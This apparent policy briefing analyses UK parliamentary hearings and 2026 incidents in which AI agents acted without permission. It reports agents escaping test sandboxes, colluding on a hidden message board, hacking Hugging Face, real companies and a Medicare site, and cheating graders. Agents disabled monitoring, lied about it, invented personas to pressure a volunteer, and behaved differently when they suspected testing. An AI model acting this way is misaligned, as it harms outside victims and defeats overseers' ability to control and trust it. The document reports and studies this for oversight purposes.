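Kokotajlo used to work on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. He told MPs that companies were building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them, and called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that he left OpenAI because he came to believe it would not behave responsibly as it pursued superintelligence.

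He also said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. The second claim is more useful to a committee than a general warning because it is about whether particular documents exist. If they do, they are presumably in San Francisco, where an order from the Commons has no effect.

Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology "dangerous". He pointed out that avoiding the word does not make the technology safer. He acknowledged that he had left in late 2024 and that the culture may have changed since. Kokotajlo had left earlier that year. Neither man was at OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the event that had made the hearing urgent, so they could tell MPs about the company's culture but had no inside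 knowledge of the break-in.

Koopman also reported that a former OpenAI researcher told the committee that an Anthropic employee saw a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity. The claim is second-hand and such an estimate is hard to check, but it shows what at least one person inside a developer believed. Anthropic's representative was due in the same room within the hour.

The other two witnesses on the programme were Lynch and Irving. Lynch had led a 2025 study with Anthropic in which AI models, placed in staged scenarios, sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and then as chief scientist at AISI, the government body that tests their models.

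### What the companies said

OpenAI gave the clearest answer. When members asked whether there would be more cases of AI systems acting outside their limits, its representative replied, "I cannot assure the committee". Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that OpenAI also told MPs that more incidents might come to light. Duff Gordon was OpenAI's only witness on the programme, so the words are presumably his.

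The answer was honest but worrying. Developers of most technologies cannot promise that nothing more will go wrong, but in this case incidents that have yet to come to light may already have happened. If so, the company either does not know what its own systems have done or has not finished telling people. MPs could not establish which by questioning a policy executive in a shared one-hour session. They would have needed OpenAI's records, or someone who had examined them.

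The developers gave the committee no common answer on what the law should require. The next day, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement of its new inquiry, Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He had some reason to play up the disagreement, since the inquiry was meant to propose such rules, and he did not say which company had taken which view. By his account, compulsory testing and incident reporting remained open questions after the hearing. His account also makes it harder for ministers to argue that the industry as a whole is for or against regulation.

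The former employees had told MPs bluntly that competition was already pushing companies to take far too much risk. The companies' failure to agree on rules lends some support to that claim. If each developer wants different requirements, none can count on its rivals to accept the same burdens.

### What the officials said

Byrne said senior officials admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". Three weeks earlier, Narayan had written that ministers were keeping all options under consideration. The officials were plainer and spoke in public, so MPs can cite their admission whenever a minister implies that the government has a plan.

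The civil servants could say little more, because they give evidence on behalf of ministers and do not offer personal views on policy. If ministers have not decided, officials can only say so. The committee could have asked a minister what was causing the delay and when it would end, but Narayan was not on the programme, although he had told Byrne that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October.

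The committee asked the companies how they work with AISI, and De Zoete's presence then let it check their answers with AISI itself. However, AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, which limits how frank its director can be. He would be taking a risk if he told MPs in public that one of the four had been uncooperative.

AISI will also share some of its knowledge with a body that this committee cannot easily scrutinise. On the day of the hearing, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside the security service, which will draw on experts from AISI and elsewhere. Constantin quotes him saying it would "separate the bluster from the realities". MI5 answers to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which meets mostly in private, rather than to departmental select committees.

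### The companies' own case

All four developers came voluntarily, at three weeks' notice, and Parliament could not have forced their chief executives to attend. They can also defend their choice of witnesses. The committee had announced questions about regulation, and a head of policy can say what regulation the company would accept. A researcher may know exactly why a safeguard failed but cannot speak for the company on regulation.

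OpenAI gave a fuller account in the United States, after members of Congress wrote to it about the summer's incidents. It told them it was building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). It had already disclosed the incidents in July and explained them to specialists at Black Hat USA, a security conference. This is fairly open by the standards of most industries.

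Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August and received a reply three weeks later. In a follow-up published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), he called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. He also said that the material it did send showed serious security errors, including badly isolated test environments.

Raw logs might show an attacker how to repeat the break-in, or contain other people's data. These are fair reasons not to publish them, but weaker reasons to withhold them from an official investigator bound to secrecy. The exchange also suggests that a British committee can expect little from a polite request, since an American lawmaker had asked for the same kind of evidence in the company's own country and been refused.

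Casar's letter illustrates another problem with relying on companies to volunteer information. OpenAI's account of its mistakes gave him material for new criticism that he would not have had if the company had said nothing. Companies could use this to argue for gentler treatment, but it is also an argument for compulsory reporting, which would apply to careful and secretive developers alike.

### Did the format work?

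Hearing from the former staff first was a good decision. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, members immediately put the former staff's evidence to the companies, so the policy executives had to respond to specific claims from named people. Those are harder to dismiss than questions an MP reads from a briefing note. The order also gave members, few of whom have worked in AI, an hour of expert help just before they questioned the companies.

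The order of the panels also affected the coverage. Koopman's article on the former employees appeared at 3.49pm, while the companies were still due to be giving evidence, and its headline was "catastrophically high". OpenAI's refusal to give an assurance was also reported, but a company defending its safety work at half past three was bound to struggle for attention. Anyone who thinks the companies deserved an equal hearing can reasonably complain about this.

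The former employees also seem to have influenced the committee's report. *Guardrails for growth*, which members agreed four weeks after the hearing, says that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks. It cites as evidence the answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23. These questions came early in the hearing, so the first panel probably gave all the answers. The report's premise therefore seems to depend heavily on people who had left the industry, though the summer's incidents also support it.

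The committee heard only from policy staff, so it mainly missed detail. It could have asked an engineer how long OpenAI's agents were active before anyone noticed, or which alarms failed. It could have asked a chief executive to commit, on the record, to telling AISI about the next incident within a fixed number of days. A head of policy usually has to agree such a promise with head office beforehand, and would need to answer technical questions in writing afterwards.

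More senior or more technical witnesses would not have solved everything. Schroepfer was Facebook's chief technology officer and knew its systems, but in 2018 MPs still thought he had left too much out. He had no obligation to bring documents, and MPs had no independent record to check his answers against. Both limits also applied in October 2026, and would have applied to any witness the companies sent.

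The committee can try again under its standing inquiry, in which it has promised to check what companies tell it against independent evidence. It also plans to compare the companies' procedures for testing and incident reporting with the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It could start by writing to each company separately to ask how many incidents it has had and when, because a vague answer is easier to spot on paper than in a crowded hearing. If Google DeepMind declined, members could summon its leaders, who are based in London. They would mostly have to rely on the other three to answer voluntarily.

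## What have laboratory incidents taught Parliament?

In the three months before MPs questioned the developers in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the Australian government all disclosed cases of AI agents acting against outside people or systems without anyone's permission. Before these disclosures, MPs and ministers had mostly discussed such behaviour as a future possibility. Most of the details came from the organisations whose controls had failed, so it matters how soon they noticed, whom they told and what they left out.

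### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents that got stuck began leaving messages for each other on an internal service they used to install software. They found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

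METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent became an organiser and gave out hundreds of assignments.

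The agents were trying to cheat. They had quickly found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work, but they wrongly believed that the automated marking system would also check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of this improved their scores.

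Rough told MPs in a Commons Library briefing, published the day before the October hearing, that the agents also took steps to conceal their activity. METR found some successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it on a small scale.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and recognised the message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using. The security team closed the routes it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents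 had a new message board running the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after a separate alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

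OpenAI's first announcement left out the message board and the June alert, and said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. More details came out over the next five weeks, first at a security conference and then in the technical report. An MP who had read only the July announcement would not have known that OpenAI's staff had seen the problem coming.

METR's investigation can't show why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The agreed period began on 26 June, but METR examined what the agents did, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of METR's work. The public therefore has little evidence of what staff decided on 27 June beyond OpenAI's own account. OpenAI accepts that early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

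METR is open about other limits. Its team spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable". It took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

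### What Anthropic and AISI found in their own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. On 27 July it tried to notify all three but could at first reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

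Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, models took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers in the hour before the hosting site's security systems removed it.

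Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in what the model was trying to do. That view is reasonable for much of what happened, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has no reason to spare the targets. It is harder to accept for the worst incident, because the older model involved, Opus 4.7, eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. A newer model in a different incident did stop, though only after it had broken in.

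AISI's case is the most awkward for the government because AISI is part of it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that staff ran 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that it was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

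The AISI incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in and two days after Anthropic stopped all its own hacking tests. AISI was still running its test with open internet access and no live monitoring designed for it. Its security team noticed on 28 July, when a general monitoring system flagged unusual data leaving the network, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI says it did not revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved, and the week of OpenAI's announcement would have been a good time to do so.

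AISI published its account on 4 August, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It did well to report its own mistake within a week. But MPs could not follow up in person for some time, because AISI had still not confirmed the July meeting request that Byrne complained about.

Both Anthropic and AISI said they were arranging for METR to review their incidents too. That would make one non-profit the main outside investigator of all three. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

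### The cases that came out in the autumn

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent doing ordinary research into medical spending failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

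OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there found the message the following afternoon. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

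Anthony Albanese, the Australian Prime Minister, made the breach public on 24 September. He said that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported his anger at the delay. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the Australian government took nine days to pass the message up and several more to tell the public.

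Australian legislators know this because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in November. MPs at Westminster have seen no similar correspondence showing when British officials learned of the summer's incidents.

OpenAI did not volunteer every case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 7 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the site.

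On 20 October OpenAI described two more incidents from that month, in which agents doing coding jobs for its staff each weakened a system meant to catch misbehaviour. On 3 October one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had told it earlier not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it treated that as a reason to silence the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent removed a monitor while moving a program and then told the user that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation" yet.

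OpenAI suggested that the agents may simply have been too persistent. It did not class the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

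OpenAI's witness told MPs on 13 October that more incidents might come to light, as Constantin reported. The company had discovered the second monitoring case a week before he spoke, and it published both a week after his evidence. He may not have known about them, and companies need time to investigate before they publish. MPs could still fairly ask OpenAI in writing what it knew on the day it gave evidence.

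### How long did disclosure take?

The table gives the dates for each case, with the time since the previous step in brackets. The Parliament column includes only committee letters, hearings and ministerial statements, so a member may have mentioned a case in passing earlier.

| Case | Happened | Responsible organisation knew | Public | Reached Parliament | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days after it began) | 21 July (1 day) | 4 September, SIT Committee letter (45 days) | Yes, but Hugging Face had already reported a break-in |
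| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July (about 3 months or more for the earliest) | 30 July (6 days) | 7 September, ministerial statement (39 days) | Yes |
| Test of hacking skills (AISI) | 25–28 July | 28 July (3 days) | 4 August (7 days) | 7 September, ministerial statement (34 days) | Yes |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | 24 September (at least 43 days) | OpenAI gave evidence on 13 October (19 days) | In part: OpenAI told the agency, and Albanese told the public |
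| Weakened monitoring (OpenAI) | 3 and 6 October | 6 October for the second case | 20 October (14 days) | Published a week after OpenAI's evidence | Yes |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose the Hugging Face incident, where it had the least choice. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI before long. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the breach, and the company took about four weeks after recording it to tell the agency.

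Anthropic's response shows that a company can move faster when nobody is pressing it. It contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents and published three days after that. But it was slow to notice them. The evidence of the April break-in had been in its files for about three months, and it went looking only because of another company's bad news.

Parliament was also slow. In the United States, Ogles (2026), who chairs a House of Representatives subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive ten days after the first announcement. The SIT Committee wrote to a minister 45 days after the announcement. Parliament's August recess explains much of the gap, but a committee chair can send a letter at any time. Byrne's committee did write to the developers, but it published its questions two days before the Medicare breach became public, so none of them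 covered it.

### Did the minister answer the committee's questions?

Onwurah's letter, which the House of Commons published, reached the government on Friday 4 September and contained four requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in. The following Monday, Narayan issued a written statement on the summer's incidents. Written statements are not delivered in the chamber, so members could not immediately question him about it.

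| The SIT Committee asked | The statement of 7 September | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the incident mean for the UK's AI safety framework? | Incidents show that safeguards can fall behind capabilities; ministers will consider changes to cyber-security codes and guidance | Partly |
| What reporting requirements apply to such incidents, and are they adequate? | Nothing | No |
| What has the government discussed with developers, and how confident is it in their testing before release? | Describes AISI's work with developers in general terms | No |
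| Are voluntary commitments still enough, or is the government considering new legal requirements? | Lists spending, guidance and a bill on critical services, but takes no position on developers | No |

Officials had probably drafted most of the statement before the letter arrived, and it does not mention the committee, so it would be unfair to judge it as a reply. The committee does not appear to have published any reply by early December, 11 weeks after Onwurah's deadline of 18 September. Her committee lost its claim to lead on AI in the same month, which may have made her letter easier to set aside.

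Narayan's later remark to Byrne about keeping every option open partly answers the fourth question, since it means ministers had not ruled out new legal requirements. The question about reporting was factual, and officials could have answered it in a paragraph. If no requirement existed, saying so would have led to the obvious question of whether to create one.

The committee also left AISI's incident out of its questions, which covered only the Hugging Face break-in, although the AISI incident had been public for a month. Ministers can reasonably say that they do not know what happens inside an American company, but not that they do not know what happens inside AISI. Onwurah could have asked who approved the open internet access, and whether anyone reconsidered it after OpenAI's announcement.

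The statement does not give dates for when ministers learned of any of the incidents, including AISI's. Without those dates, MPs cannot tell whether the government heard from developers privately or read their public announcements. Private notice would suggest that voluntary cooperation was working fairly well.

Most of the measures Narayan announced would help potential victims. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a team that can respond when AI agents cause an incident. The government's National Cyber Security Centre published advice in August on using agents safely. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations in health, energy and transport manage their risks better. These measures are useful, and a hospital needs good defences whoever attacks it, but they would not have required OpenAI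 to stop its test on 27 June.

### Were these accidents in testing or failures of containment?

The government is fairly calm about the incidents. Narayan stressed that every incident happened in a testing or development environment. Developers had sometimes deliberately reduced safeguards, and some environments were badly set up or contained impossible tasks. He argued that existing security measures, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

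The companies' evidence mostly supports him. Anthropic says it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked its connections beforehand and watched the logs live. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

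But if the precautions were well known, it is troubling that three of the best-informed organisations in the field had not taken them. OpenAI did have monitoring, which raised an alert on 27 June, but the people who saw it let the test go on. The company then repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but within two days of testing resuming, agents had got round the repairs using previously unknown flaws. Standard precautions can limit the damage from an unknown flaw, but Narayan's "almost certainly" seems too strong for this case.

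Narayan's statement also said that in each incident the affected organisations had met the cyber-security standards that applied to them. This too is hard to reconcile with the evidence, because Anthropic says its models got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. If both accounts are right, meeting the standards offered little protection.

Critics see a failure of containment at the companies that are supposed to be best at it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called it reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after it had detected problems, and sent the company 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity by an investigator of the break-in, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.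 OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", which makes this view hard to dismiss as mere hostility from outsiders.

The incidents as a whole are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were, though some commentators suspected this, as Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported. Hugging Face reported the first break-in before OpenAI did, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed that agents in AISI's test had broken its rules. AISI has no model to sell, and the affair made it look careless.

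The autumn's cases make the government's interpretation harder to defend. The Medicare agent was still an internal system without the usual safeguards, but nobody had set it a hacking challenge. The agents that first left each other notes in May were also working on ordinary tasks, one of which involved a missing protein file. In October the agents were doing routine programming for OpenAI's staff. Narayan's description broadly fitted the cases he was discussing on 7 September, but a minister who repeated it in December would leave out the most relevant evidence.

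The government is probably right that better precautions would have stopped most of these incidents. That should reassure MPs only if they have grounds to think developers now take those precautions. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all promised changes, including closer monitoring and tighter control of internet access, but so far MPs are relying mainly on the organisations' own assurances.

### What can MPs learn from an incident?

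An incident is good evidence that a particular control failed, because someone can trace what happened. It can also show how an organisation works under pressure. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how important the message board was, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had recognised it in June. An MP can ask why that information went no further, or who now has the authority to stop a test, without understanding the software.

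Parliament can learn very little from the incidents about how often such problems happen. Anthropic found problems in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found them in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. Both sets of figures include Mythos 5, so most of the difference presumably comes from the tests. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and used a very difficult challenge, which in some runs was wrongly presented as impossible to solve within the rules. A minister could not tell from either figure what to expect in a British company that uses the same models for its accounts.

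The count of incidents also depends on which developers have looked for them. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out the same kind of review it had done. Narayan's statement did not mention Google DeepMind or Meta, which may have had no incidents or may have searched less thoroughly. Both companies appeared before MPs in October, when MPs could usefully have asked whether each had searched its own past tests and how many runs it had covered.

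According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation would need to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether a developer's training methods encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR says this could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company. A committee can't do that in an afternoon, but it can use these questions to judge whether a published account is complete. By that standard, the accounts of the Hugging Face break-in are fairly strong on what the agents did but much weaker on whether the fixes will work.

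Conclusions about the AI systems that people already use are the hardest to draw. Lowenstein Sandler warns its clients that AISI's report is not evidence about ordinary use, and the same applies to most of the other cases. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own test of a single kind of exercise, and a large reduction still leaves some risk when agents run in huge numbers. The October monitoring cases are probably the closest guide, since those agents were doing the kind of programming that businesses now give them every day. However, OpenAI has published how many cases it noticed but not how many jobs its agents completed without trouble.

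## What can Parliament learn from government testing?

Most of what MPs know about the summer's incidents came from the organisations whose agents caused them. AISI is the obvious source of a second opinion. It is a state body whose staff understand how the models work and can often use them before public release. But AISI depends on developers for access and publishes only some of its results, and the newest models often detect signs that they are being tested.

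### How does AISI test a model?

AISI needs an agreement with the developer before it can test a model. Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister at the Bletchley Park summit, told MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), that testers should get a model in the form the public will get it. If a company is launching a chatbot, testers can use the chatbot, but if it will let anyone download the model, they need the whole model, because a criminal could retrain it. The agreements gave AISI "logging-free access", which stops a company from using the testers' questions in later models. This also protects the government, because a well-informed question about a weapon can reveal sensitive information.

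The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses to look for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and that governments have a role in dealing with. These include hacking, scientific knowledge that someone could misuse, other kinds of crime, and AI systems that act harmfully without proper human oversight.

AISI's tests vary with the risk. To test hacking ability, it builds "cyber ranges", which imitate an organisation's computer network, and has the model try to break in. To test safeguards, its staff search for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. To find out the most a model could do if misused, they test it with its safeguards switched off.

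Raw scores mean little to non-specialists, so AISI often compares models with people. It works out how long a skilled person would need for each task, then finds the longest tasks the model can complete. AISI gives its findings to the developer, which can then fix weak safeguards. AISI also publishes some of the findings.

| Stage | What the public can see | What usually stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
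| Agreement | Which companies cooperate | Detailed terms of access |
| Choice of risks | The list of risk areas | Any intelligence behind the choice |
| Tests | The design of some tests, in outline | Exact tasks, which a developer could otherwise train a model to pass |
| Report to the developer | Whatever AISI or the company chooses to quote | The report itself |
| Publication | Selected results | Many results on individual models |

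### What reaches Parliament?

No law requires the AI Security Institute (AISI) to send its test results to Parliament, so MPs mostly rely on what is public. The broadest source is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it AISI's first public overview of how the most advanced systems are changing.

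The clearest improvement found in government testing is in safeguards. AISI's staff needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But several hours is not long for a determined criminal, and staff could still get round the protections of every system they tested. Some companies' protections were better than others'.

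The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not much help to an MP who is preparing to question four developers and wants to know whose safeguards were worst. This is because it presents aggregated results to show general trends, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) by techUK, the technology industry's trade body. The government also says the Trends Report is not meant to make policy recommendations, so MPs have to work out for themselves what the trends mean for the law.

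Parliamentary questions have produced less. In February 2026 an MP asked ministers what assessment they had made of the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan replied 13 days later with four sentences about AISI's purpose and no assessment. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records a slightly more useful answer from a minister in the Lords, who said that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators. But none of those regulators covers how a company builds its models.

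Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers, and companies would share less if AISI published their trade secrets. But MPs cannot tell which reason applies to an unpublished result, or whether a developer asked for it to stay private. AISI could safely disclose how many models it tested in the past year, how many of those results it published, and whether any company has a say over publication.

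### How fast are models getting better at hacking?

AISI's best-known measurement is how long a hacking task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Repeating this measurement for each new model shows a trend.

AISI first estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 newer models had brought the figure below five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Narayan's statement in September used the round figure of five months, counting from late 2024. Over two years, a length that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold. AISI says the strongest models since February have improved faster still.

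These estimates become less certain as models improve, because few tasks in the set are long enough for the models to fail. AISI has responded by building harder tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest range so far, which has stronger defences. The National Cyber Security Centre advised on the series that includes this range. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

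This is strong evidence, and MPs can see why without understanding the software. AISI's engineers had not planted a way in, so the models must have found unintended weaknesses. Luck could not explain 12 successes out of 12. However, the test was a simulation, and AISI had switched off safeguards that public users would face. The result shows that the models have this ability, but not how often people will manage to misuse it.

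Those safeguards are less reassuring when anyone can download a model and remove them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a freely available model could match the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, by about the middle of 2027. The size of this gap may be the most useful figure AISI has published for a committee deciding how quickly to act.

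The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has to make sure that a model has really done the task. In July it tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most denied it when asked. One model, given a task that AISI had made impossible by mistake, kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its count of cheating as a minimum because its detection software may have missed some.

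### What happens when a model suspects a test?

Hacking tests mostly measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure how it behaves when it has a chance to deceive or disobey someone. Alignment tests are much easier to spoil. If a model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would elsewhere.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its train of thought.

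Other published figures are lower, partly because they count different things.

| Model and test | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, AISI | 96% of cases | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI | 85% of runs | The model suspected that someone was examining it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own audits | 43% of transcripts | Signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a particular choice |

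The GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from AISI's November letter to the Prime Minister. The last row comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Anthropic's comparable figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%.

The better an unsafe model is at detecting tests, the weaker a good result is as evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an MP thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model always behaves well in the test, and an unsafe one that doesn't detect the test behaves well 30% of the time. A good result then raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 77%. If the unsafe model instead detects the test and behaves well 95% of the time, the same result raises the chance to only 51%, so the MP learns almost nothing.

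Some researchers think it is already severe. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, argues that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control. On this view, models will look increasingly safe whether or not they are.

That goes further than the 96% figure can support. A model can suspect that it might be in a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic asks Claude to do this, and says the model may mention its suspicion. It also matters how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so almost all the time, its good behaviour in tests may carry over to real use, because it cannot tell the two apart. Cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness changes behaviour, in which direction or by how much. A committee could reasonably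 ask every developer for that measurement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

AISI and Anthropic both investigated Mythos 5's attempt to push malicious code on a real volunteer in July, and both found the model the most aggressive of those they tested. They disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would explain the improvement, but so would being better at recognising a test. Until this is settled, MPs should be wary of any company that presents improved test results as proof of improved behaviour.

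Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran versions of the institute's July test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often concluded, through unsound reasoning, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

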